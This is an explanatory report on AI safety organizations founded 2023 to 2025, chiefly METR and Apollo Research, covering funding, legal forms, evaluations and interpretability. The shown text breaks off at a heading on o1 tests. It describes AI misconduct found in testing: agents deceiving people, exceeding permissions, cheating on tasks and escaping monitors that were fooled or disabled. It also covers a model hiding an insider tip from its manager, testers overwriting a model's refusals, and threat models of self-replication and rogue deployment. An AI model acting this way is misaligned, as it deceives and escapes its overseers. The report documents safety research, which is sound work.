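# AI safety research organizations founded from 2023 to 2025 and how they started

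## What a new AI safety organization needed in early 2023

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause severe harm and how people might prevent it. Before 2023, its researchers worked mostly inside the companies that build such systems, in university groups, or at a few nonprofits. Between 2023 and 2025, some of them founded new organizations to do this work outside the companies. METR and Apollo Research test AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior. Palisade Research shows the public and policymakers the risks of AI, Timaeus bases its work on a single mathematical theory of how neural networks learn, and Goodfire and Transluce make tools for looking inside AI systems. Their founders needed a research plan, a legal entity that could receive money and hire people, and a funder.

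### The field before 2023, and what changed

The field was small. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese (2023, updated 2025) guessed that OpenAI and DeepMind each had 5 to 20 people working on safety, Anthropic 10 to 40, and the London startup Conjecture 5 to 15. From these figures, salaries and overheads, McAleese estimated that the four companies together spent about $32 million a year on safety (range $19 million to $54 million). University groups included Jacob Steinhardt's at Berkeley, Sam Bowman's at New York University and David Krueger's at Cambridge. The nonprofits included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR.

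Two events in November 2022 changed the prospects of anyone hoping to start an AI safety organization. On November 11 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. Its collapse ended the Future Fund, a charity program that had given an estimated $32 million to AI safety between February and August of that year. On November 30 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in March 2023 it released GPT-4, a much stronger model.

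Public and government interest rose quickly. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most general AI models, and in November it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. By March 2024 the United States, Britain and Japan had new AI safety institutes. Founders could now expect officials to want technical advice and perhaps outside tests of company models, though no law yet required such tests.

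Funding prospects worsened at first. The future grants that other funders had expected from FTX's Future Fund mattered more than the grants it had already made. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, had predicted that the fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. Its chief executive, Berger (2024), wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that FTX's collapse cut the organization's estimate of future funding for such work by more than half. Open Philanthropy's own available assets also fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's stock price fell.

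Open Philanthropy responded by pausing most new commitments in AI safety, pandemic preparedness and the growth of the effective altruism community. Karnofsky (2023) explained in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* that staff had ranked nearly all the grants they had made in those areas over the previous 18 months and set a new bar for funding. About 40% of the money would have cleared that bar. Another 30% would have qualified only under certain conditions, such as the grant taking little time to investigate. The pause lasted until about the end of December 2022, and Karnofsky expected total spending to hold steady or grow. A founder applying in early 2023 therefore faced a more selective funder with about as much to spend, and had one fewer large funder to turn to.

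### Evaluation and interpretability

Most of the new organizations proposed one or both of two kinds of research.

An evaluation is a designed test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, usually tied to a specific risk such as deception. Testing for deception directly is awkward because a clear positive result would mean that the tester had a dangerously deceptive model. In its 2023 launch announcement, Apollo Research proposed testing for the components of deception one at a time: whether the model has goals, whether it can work out which intermediate steps would serve them, and whether it has situational awareness, meaning information about what it is and where it is running. To test situational awareness, a tester might ask a model to sort transcripts of safety tests from transcripts of ordinary use. A model that sorts them far better than chance has one of the things it would need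 to behave well only when watched.

A known weakness of behavioral tests like these is that a capable enough model could do the right thing during the test and something else later. Apollo's founders expected that such models would eventually fool every purely behavioral evaluation.

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behavior by examining its internal computations. Suppose someone trains a model to write sound computer code unless a request contains a certain rare phrase, which makes it insert a security hole. Programmers call this a backdoor. A behavioral test will miss it unless the tester happens to type the phrase. An interpretability researcher looks for the backdoor in the network's weights, the numbers set by training. Researchers can also plant backdoors to test interpretability tools, since they already know what the tools should find.

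A neural network's internal computations are hard to read. The network turns its input into long lists of numbers, and each position in a list is called a "neuron". A single neuron very often takes part in representing several unrelated concepts, because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition.

A toy case with two neurons and three concepts shows how it can work. Let the network represent each concept as a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

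- concept A is (1, 0)
- concept B is (−0.5, 0.87)
- concept C is (−0.5, −0.87)

Multiplying the neurons' values by a concept's direction and adding the results gives the strength of that concept, with anything below zero treated as absent. If only A is present, the neurons hold (1, 0). The reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so only A registers as present. If two concepts are present, each reads at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. The scheme works when few concepts are present at once, which is normal in language because any one sentence is about very little of what a model has learned. However, the first neuron is hard to interpret by itself because it responds to all three concepts.

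A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing this. It is a second, small network that researchers train on the activity of the first. It takes in a list of activations x and rewrites it as a much longer list of non-negative numbers f, called features, nearly all of them zero. From f it then computes a reconstruction x̂ of the original. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes activity in the features, so the network learns to represent each input with as few features as it can. The researcher picks λ, which sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparseness. In the toy case, a well-trained autoencoder would find the three directions and represent (1, 0) as feature A with strength 1 and no other features. With a real model, people read the passages of text that activate a feature and try to label it. The labels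 are guesses, the reconstruction always loses some information, and the training objective does not guarantee that the features are the units the model computes with.

### Fiscal sponsors, charities and public benefit corporations

A group of researchers needed a legal entity to receive a foundation grant. Founders had three main options: they could operate under an existing charity, set up a new one, or form a company.

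The quickest option is usually to use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives donations, employs staff and handles compliance for a project without charitable status of its own. In the comprehensive version, which Takagi (2016) describes in *Fiscal Sponsorship*, donors and foundations give to the sponsor, which earmarks the money for the project and normally keeps a fee. The sponsor owns the project's assets and is responsible for its debts. The project has no separate legal existence, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscally sponsored entities … Model A* stresses, and the sponsor's board can dismiss the project's leaders, subject to their contracts. The founders keep the right to end the agreement and take the project to another qualified sponsor. In a looser version, the founders have their own legal entity, which owns the project, and the sponsor passes grants on to it. Apollo started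 under a sponsor, the research charity Rethink Priorities, before its founders had decided what legal form they wanted.

A group that wants its own charity in the United States applies for 501(c)(3) status under the federal tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but nobody can invest, because a charity has no shares to sell and can't distribute profits. According to the Tennessee Nonprofit Network, no person owns the charity or its assets, including the founder. The IRS's *Organizational test* requires a charity to dedicate its assets permanently to an exempt purpose, so if it closes, whatever is left must go to another exempt purpose or to a government. The board of directors hires and replaces the chief executive. A founder often picks the first board, but ordinarily has no shares with which to outvote it later.

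The type of company most relevant to AI safety is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the founding document to name at least one specific benefit, and requires directors to also weigh the interests of other people the company affects. Investors can buy shares in the hope of making a profit. Donations are harder to get because gifts to a company are not tax-deductible and, as Takagi notes, many private foundations have internal rules against grants to organizations without charitable status.

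Shareholders own the company, which owns its assets, and their ownership gives them control over its leadership. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of voting shares can normally remove directors with or without cause, as *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017) sets out, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders generally need a cause to remove them. Founders are therefore very hard to remove while they hold most of the votes, but they lose that protection if they sell their majority.

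It is less clear how much the public benefit binds anyone. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock, or a lower threshold in a listed company, may sue to enforce the balancing duty; the people the benefit is supposed to help may not. A Delaware court first ruled on what the duty means in a sale of control in July 2026, in a case about a student lender whose rescue financing could have raised two funds' stake from about 25% to about 85%. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), the judge held that directors of a PBC do not have to seek only the best price for shareholders, as directors of an ordinary company must. A board may therefore reject a higher offer for the sake of the mission, but the ruling does not require it to. Anyone who formed a PBC in 2023 or 2024 did so without this guidance.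 Founders and funders still disagree about whether safety research belongs in a company at all.

### Who could pay

Three philanthropic funders mattered most to a new organization in 2023. The figures come from McAleese. The typical grant is the median of each funder's AI safety grants over the years.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2023 | Typical grant | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | about $46 million | $257,000 | Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna |
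| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $30 million | $100,000 | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $4.3 million | $25,000 | Individual donors and Open Philanthropy |

Open Philanthropy advises donors and does not hold the money itself, most of which comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Open Philanthropy accounted for 57% of the roughly $80 million in the table, and with Tallinn's fund it accounted for about 95%. The Long-Term Future Fund was only partly a separate source, since Open Philanthropy had supplied about 40% of its money in 2022. The total leaves out smaller funds, individual gifts and what companies spent on their own teams, so the true shares were somewhat lower.

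Grant size further limited a new organization's choice of funders. Apollo's eight founding staff estimated that they needed $1.4 million more than they had for their first year. That was less than Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant of $1.67 million, though a few very large grants pull that average far above the median. It was equal to fourteen typical grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund suited a single researcher trying out an idea. If Open Philanthropy turned a team down, it was hard to raise the money elsewhere.

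AI safety funding remained concentrated. Around the end of 2024, Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that more than half of philanthropic AI safety money came from Good Ventures, and noted that organizations it supported often got 80% of their funding from it. Open Philanthropy agreed that this was a problem, and its staff wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that many of their top grantees wanted only a minority of their income to come from any single source. In 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving to reflect a "growing multidonor orientation", according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Yet its share of funding seems to have risen as the field grew. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list of funders from mid-2026, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants for 2025 at about $400 million,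 a little over 70% of the total for all listed funders, with some double counting. The list shows other donors catching up in 2026, including the OpenAI Foundation with an expected $250 million.

Venture capital was the other possible source of funding. By the time of McAleese's survey, investors had put $25 million into Conjecture and more than $7 billion into Anthropic. The Anthropic figure was over twenty times the amount Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety since 2017, about $336 million. But venture investors buy shares, which rules out a 501(c)(3), and they want a product with customers. In early 2023 it was uncertain who, if anyone, would pay for safety evaluations or interpretability tools.

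### Which organizations count, and from when

The six main cases, METR, Apollo, Palisade, Timaeus, Goodfire and Transluce, became organizations in their own right between 2023 and 2025. All do technical research on advanced AI from outside the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each also left enough of a public record to compare its founding plan with what followed. "Founding plan" means the agenda, budget and intended legal form in the launch announcement or first public documents, though not every founder stated all three. The main cases exclude grantmakers, training programs and pure advocacy groups. Palisade is a borderline case because it does research largely to show the results to policymakers.

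Requiring a public record favors organizations that survived and published a lot, so these six are a poor basis for estimating a new AI safety group's odds of success. Shorter accounts of five other foundings, and of some organizations that did not last, correct this bias slightly.

Several projects had a name, staff and a budget well before they had a legal entity, so this report dates each organization's founding to its public launch under its own name and leadership, even if a fiscal sponsor still employed its staff. It treats any later incorporation as a separate event. The report also includes teams that grew up inside another organization if they separated from it between 2023 and 2025, and orders them by when their work began. METR comes first because it started in 2022, as a team within the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in 2023.

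## METR: a project inside another nonprofit becomes independent (2022 to 2023)

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies what AI systems can do on their own and whether their developers might lose control of them. Beth Barnes began the work in 2022 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit run by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. Barnes had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, whose models the team would later assess. According to METR's staff page *Beth Barnes*, she worked at DeepMind on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. At OpenAI, she helped develop safety targets and checked code-writing models before release for misalignment, meaning goals that people did not intend.

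### Incubation at ARC

The team first worked under the name ARC Evals. ARC gave it a legal home, much as a fiscal sponsor would, though ARC was a research group with its own agenda. ARC also had funding, including about $1.5 million in grants that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2022. An early ARC Evals home page listed two advisers, Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as partners whose models the team was evaluating. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when it recommended the grants. Christiano's reputation probably helped the team get a pre-release version of GPT-4, which a few unknown researchers would have struggled to do. The team's connections also exposed it to doubts about its independence, because Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic.

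ARC Evals announced on September 19, 2023 that it would leave ARC. On December 4 it renamed itself METR and said it was spinning off into a standalone 501(c)(3) charity, after what METR's *Updates* page calls an incubation period. By then the two parts of ARC had little work in common, which is the most likely reason for the split. Christiano's researchers worked on alignment theory, while Barnes's team ran experiments on commercial models and negotiated with the companies that owned them. Barnes's team had described itself as "largely siloed" from the rest of ARC.

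### Replication tests and the safeguards attached to them

ARC Evals began with the question of whether an AI system could survive on a rented server, get money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. The team called this autonomous replication. It reasoned that a system with harmful goals does limited damage if people can switch it off, but nobody could put an upper limit on the damage from one that copies itself and resists shutdown. The test also gave companies a simple way to argue that a model is safe, since a model that can't manage the basic steps of replication is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever its goals are.

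That argument fails once a model passes the test, so in the second half of the agenda, ARC Evals proposed what a company should have to do then: protect the model against theft, monitor it well enough to catch unintended actions quickly, and show that it consistently behaves as its users and developers intend. Companies would adopt these standards voluntarily, and ARC Evals might certify those that met them. The team presented this as an idea it was exploring and did not promise to set standards.

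In September 2023, a week after announcing its departure from ARC, the team published a description of what it called Responsible Scaling Policies, in which a company commits in advance to particular safeguards if its models reach particular levels of ability. This part of the plan spread quickly, and by February 2025 METR listed published policies from eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. But each company wrote its own policy, and METR did not become the certifier that ARC Evals had imagined. In 2024 METR corrected a widespread belief that it was already an auditor, explaining that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

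### What the GPT-4 and Claude tests could show

ARC published an account of its tests on GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude on March 17, 2023, according to METR's *Research* page. Barnes explained in Filan's 2024 interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that the testers could not fine-tune GPT-4, meaning train it further on examples of the task. As a result, they couldn't tell whether it failed because it lacked the ability or because of a habit that a little training would remove.

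The testers partly made up for this by hand. GPT-4 was poor at using websites, but the team expected someone to build better browsing tools soon, so a person acted as the browser, describing each page and clicking where the model asked. The early version of GPT-4 also often referred to text that wasn't there. The testers thought OpenAI could easily train this away, so they corrected these errors to see how the model handled later steps, and it still failed. Since GPT-4 could not do anything dangerous even with help, Barnes and Filan agreed that the result gave a rough upper bound on what it could do alone.

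In the episode the public remembers, GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. The testers had hinted to the model that such a worker could be useful. Barnes considered the episode the least important, called it "just us messing around," and did not think it demonstrated a capability.

The team's first full report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), was more systematic. The team built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude. Each agent was a language model inside a program that repeatedly prompted it for an action, carried out the action on a computer and added the result to the next prompt. All four tried the same 12 tasks, for 48 runs in total. The easiest task was to find a password in a set of files.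 Harder ones included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, installing another language model on a rented server, and stealing a real student's university login with a fake email. The student had consented, and the testers intercepted the emails and wrote the replies.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing attempt, an agent built on GPT-4 took more than a hundred actions. It planned sensibly, researched its target online and drafted a personal invitation to an event at Harvard, but it had researched a different person with the same name. Ten times during that run, the model refused to continue. The testers were assessing its abilities rather than its willingness to use them, so they replaced each refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let it continue.

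The team chose tasks that were easier than replicating in the real world, so an agent that failed them was very unlikely to be capable of replication, though passing them would not show that it was. The team concluded from the failures that the four agents it tested in 2023 were far from capable of replication. It did not conclude the same about the underlying models, since someone else could build a better agent from the same model with more training or better tools. It also could not rule out replication by the next generation of models, by which it meant models with about a hundred times more effective computing power, unless developers also ran tests partway through training. The team needed harder tasks almost at once, and within two weeks of becoming METR it was offering to pay outsiders for new ones.

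### How a threat becomes a task

In the 2024 interview with Filan, Barnes described how METR designs an evaluation. Staff start with an account of how something very bad might happen, for example a model copying itself out of human control. They work out what the model would have to do. It would need computers powerful enough to run on, and if a government were trying to stop it, it might have to pay a criminal group for servers. Staff then look for a similar task that they can program and run repeatedly. This always loses some realism, because testers can't have a model commit actual crimes.

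The most realistic test might be a single task that takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars or more in computing. One such result could be luck, so METR would rather have many shorter and cheaper tasks that require the same abilities. Ideally, it would find the few decisions on which success depends, such as recognizing that a strategy has failed, and test those directly. Barnes did not think researchers could start there, because they don't know which mental abilities hold models back. Models have often passed tests that people wrongly thought would require general intelligence. A medical exam, for example, is a reasonable guide to how good a doctor a person will be, but a much worse guide for a model.

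Tasks also go wrong in ordinary ways. An engineer from Anthropic scored zero on one of METR's tasks after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that didn't work. A task that a researcher has completed on a laptop may be impossible from a data center because a website misidentifies the traffic as coming from a bot.

Testers also have to decide how much to help the model. If they adjust their instructions until it passes, they may have done the hard part themselves. METR's solution is to split the tasks into two groups. With 50 tasks, testers might use 10 to find the instructions and tools that work best, then run the other 40 without further changes. If the improvements carry over to those 40, they can be credited to the agent.

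Barnes was less worried in 2024 about models failing on purpose. She thought current models could not plan this without visible reasoning, but expected it to become more plausible. By the summer of 2025, METR was checking for it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August describes how it had AI systems review GPT-5's reasoning when it evaluated the model before release. METR concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, but it found many cases of the model cheating.

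### Leadership and money

Barnes led the project from the start but did not always run the organization. In April 2024, Emma Abele moved from president to executive director and Barnes became head of research. METR now lists Barnes as founder and chief executive. Chris Painter was its president by September 2026, when he gave written testimony to the US Senate about incidents involving AI agents.

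METR received its first large grant in October 2024, from outside the usual AI safety funders. The Audacious Project, a group of donors organized by the conference nonprofit TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project*. METR would use the money to test how well AI systems act as autonomous agents, while RAND would mostly study how people might misuse them. In August 2026 METR reported that donors had committed around $71 million in the previous six months. Its donors now include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

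METR has never accepted payment from AI companies for evaluations. Part of its job is to judge those companies' arguments that their models are safe, and depending on their fees would give it a reason to be lenient. The policy is expensive because METR has to use donations to pay researchers whom the same companies want to hire.

In 2025 METR accepted gifts from employees of the companies it was assessing if the donor was not a senior decision-maker and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. In principle, nearly half its funding could have come from people who were paid by those companies and often owned shares in them. METR now accepts no donations made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company, according to its *Why donate?* page.

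METR still depends on the companies for access to unreleased models and for what it calls "significant free tokens" (tokens are the small units of text by which companies charge for using a model). It uses the tokens for both research and evaluations. A company could withdraw the access or the tokens after an unwelcome report. METR also receives public money through a small contract to advise the European AI Office.

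### From replication to the time horizon

After the split, METR expanded its work beyond testing for replication. In May 2024 it began hiring for a project on whether AI could do AI research, and later that year it published a comparison of AI agents with human experts on such work. It also continued to study replication, publishing *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. A list of tasks that a model passes or fails is a poor way to track progress over several years, because models soon pass all the easy tasks and the list doesn't show how far they are from passing the hard ones.

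In March 2025 METR introduced a measure that avoids this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts very different kinds of tasks on one scale by timing how long people take to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The 170 tasks took people from a few seconds to eight hours and were mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

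METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs 30 minutes and another 120, the task counts as a 60-minute task, since 60 is the square root of 30 × 120. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check the runs for cheating, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write it is

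P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each model.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 goes through all three points:

| Human time t | t / h | Chance of success |
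|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.25 | 1 / 1.25 = 80% |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 1 / 2 = 50% |
| 240 minutes | 4 | 1 / 5 = 20% |

The agent's 50% horizon is one hour, but its 80% horizon, which METR also reports, is only 15 minutes, so a person who needs reliable work should expect it to handle only much shorter tasks.

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025. That 1,500-fold increase is between ten and eleven doublings in six years, or one about every seven months.

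A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people, though it is often misread as how long the system works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Their success also varies from task to task, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't complete every two-hour task half the time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed had never seen the tasks before, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new hire than for someone who knows the project. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs don't. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much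 worse when people judge the whole of their work.

Outside statisticians have mostly upheld the trend but questioned the individual numbers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed far more. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28 to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the normal spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the times for long tasks would then be too short relative to the others. The data to check this are not public.

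In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested a different assumption, that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate each time the time a human needs doubles. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that this roughly holds except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through that easier range before reaching the 2025 figures, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting the exact shape of the early curve.

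By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It then added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models were quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. Growth was still exponential on tasks with checkable answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

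METR also tested models on tasks with no automatic score. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers graded, and to rate philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also rated arguments less well than people did. METR placed the newest models' evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends on work like this to remain hard to establish.

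### The trial with open-source developers

A model that does well on isolated tasks may not help much with a real job. In 2025 METR tested this with a randomized trial, which it describes on the website of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. It recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and change. The developers supplied 246 real pieces of work, such as bugs to fix, and METR decided at random for each one whether the developer could use AI tools.

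The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts had predicted a cut of 38 to 39%. METR also found that developers consistently overestimated how much the tools helped them, which casts doubt on surveys that ask people how much time AI saves.

The random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of people who choose to use AI with people who don't. But the 16 developers were a small and unusual group. They knew their code so well that an assistant could add little, and their projects were large and old, with standards that a newcomer would find hard to follow. The tools also date from early 2025. METR has since collected newer data, and its *Progress Report* (2026) for February describes the subject as "how AI accelerates software developers". The 19% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how AI tools affect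 programmers now.

### The Frontier Risk Report

Testing a model shortly before its release, as METR did with GPT-4 and GPT-5, does not address the risks from earlier use inside the company. Companies use their strongest models internally, sometimes for months, before releasing them, and METR argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous during that time. By November 2025 METR had a larger aim, which its *Progress Report* (2025) for the autumn describes as the first comprehensive assessment of near-term risk from loss of control across the industry.

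METR published the result, the Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. METR asked whether these systems could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The idea comes from the 2023 replication tests, but by now the companies were already using the agents internally.

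METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June summarizes the argument in three parts, the first of which is about agents' ability. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. METR based this on benchmarks, on what the companies disclosed about their own use of agents, and on eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's systems.

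The second part is whether agents would try. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

The third part is whether anyone would notice. The best models could not reason at length without writing out their steps, so companies could check that writing for signs of trouble. The monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behavior but varied in quality, and a METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled some of them with modest effort.

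METR concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. This is a stronger kind of conclusion than METR could reach in 2023, because it had now seen the strongest existing models and did not have to guess what the companies were holding back. The conclusion also depends more on the companies' cooperation, since they supplied much of the evidence about monitoring and internal use, and METR can repeat the exercise only if they agree.

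## Apollo Research: one deception agenda in two halves (2023)

Apollo Research, which launched in London in May 2023, studies whether AI systems deceive the people who build and use them. Its founders planned from the start to study deception in two ways, by testing how models behave and by reading their internal computations. METR, by contrast, began with a single test, for autonomous replication, and widened its work from there. Apollo became well known for its tests. Most of its work on models' internals moved to a company, Goodfire, after two years.

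### The founders, the money and the plan

In its announcement, Apollo Research listed eight starting members. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive, grew up in Nuremberg and had moved to Britain to work on AI safety. Prospect magazine profiled him that autumn, when he was 27 and working in a Whitechapel office shared with several other AI safety teams. He said the founders had named the organization mainly after the Greek god, for his association with truth and light.

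Lee Sharkey, who led research strategy, came from the London startup Conjecture. According to his profile from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, he worked at Conjecture on sparse autoencoders as a solution to superposition. He posted interim results in December 2022, less than six months before Apollo's launch. Chris Akin ran operations and Dan Braun was lead engineer. Lucius Bushnaq, Mikita Balesni, Jérémy Scheurer and Beren Millidge completed the team, though Millidge soon left for another opportunity. Eight people was a large starting team, but many of them had worked together before and all agreed on the agenda.

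The founders expected to leave their fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, within 6 to 12 months. They had some starter funding, needed $1.4 million more for the first year, and thought they could use another $7 million to $10 million in total. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,535,480 for startup costs, slightly more than the first-year gap. It later recommended another $2,178,700 for general support. The founders wanted to rely entirely on philanthropic or public money because, like METR, they worried about depending on audit fees. They kept the option of becoming a public benefit corporation if donations ran short and they found a product that improved safety.

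Apollo planned to build behavioral tests for deception, do basic interpretability research, use both to audit AI companies' models, and advise governments. The founders put deception first because many accounts of an AI catastrophe involve a model that hides that it doesn't share its developers' aims. A deceptive model can also make a failed safety method look like a success, which misleads researchers testing other ways to make models safer. The founders argued that good detection would let researchers make many attempts at the alignment problem instead of having to get it right the first time, though they did not think detection alone would make AI safe.

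The founders wanted both kinds of research because they expected behavioral tests to fail eventually. In 2023 interpretability was not yet good enough to use on the largest models, so Apollo planned to develop it separately and combine it with the tests later. The founders also made the unusual promise that if they audited dangerous models and found their own tools inadequate, they would say so publicly and argue against building or releasing such models.

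The founders took seriously the risk that their tests could show others how to build a dangerous model. They compared testing each component of deception separately to showing that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but can't build one.

The announcement also contrasted Apollo with ARC Evals, which was testing a wider range of abilities, mostly by watching what models did. Apollo would study one problem with several tools, including interpretability from the start. Its founders called their approach "narrow and deep" and ARC's "broad and less deep". They thought a second evaluation team would be useful even without these differences, since two teams are less likely to make all the same mistakes.

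### The first year

Apollo's first widely noticed result was a demonstration for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Apollo's researchers had a language model manage a stock portfolio, pressured it with an email from a manager about the company's poor results, and then showed it an insider tip that would make one trade very profitable (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from a Chimp*). When the model later reported to the manager, it sometimes hid the tip, and its written reasoning showed that it planned to.

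The researchers presented this as proof that such behavior could happen and drew no conclusion about how often it would, which was fair given that they had tested a single scenario. According to the organization's own first-year review, Apollo Research (2024), Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, referred to the demonstration in a speech on AI and law, and the BBC and Bloomberg covered it.

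Apollo grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. By May 2024 it had received donations from seven sources and had two commercial contracts. Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had hired it to build tests for deceptive abilities. Apollo had also looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's fine-tuning service before release and advised another developer on the part of its safety policy that dealt with deception.

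According to the same review, Apollo did not share its interpretability work for the first six months because staff feared that publishing it would help companies build more capable models. They lost more from the lack of outside feedback than they had expected, though they were unsure whether the decision had been wrong given what they knew at the time.

Some projects were also too ambitious. The interpretability team tried to invent a new framework, and a method to go with it, in about nine months. The evaluation team set out to build a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately give a harmful trait so they can study it. The team wanted to show from beginning to end how training that rewards only results could make a model deceptive. The project proved far too large, and Apollo cut it down to one small part of the question.

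Apollo had no official advisers for its first nine months, only informal conversations with experts. By April 2024 it had three: Tom McGrath, Owain Evans and Daniel Kokotajlo. Fundraising took up much more of the leaders' time than they had planned. Funding problems also meant that Apollo missed out on staff, because it could not make firm offers quickly or match industry salaries. In December 2024, Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) described most of these problems as solved, but Apollo's leaders were still spending too much time on fundraising and looking for donors who would make recurring donations of at least a million dollars.

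### What the tests of o1 measured

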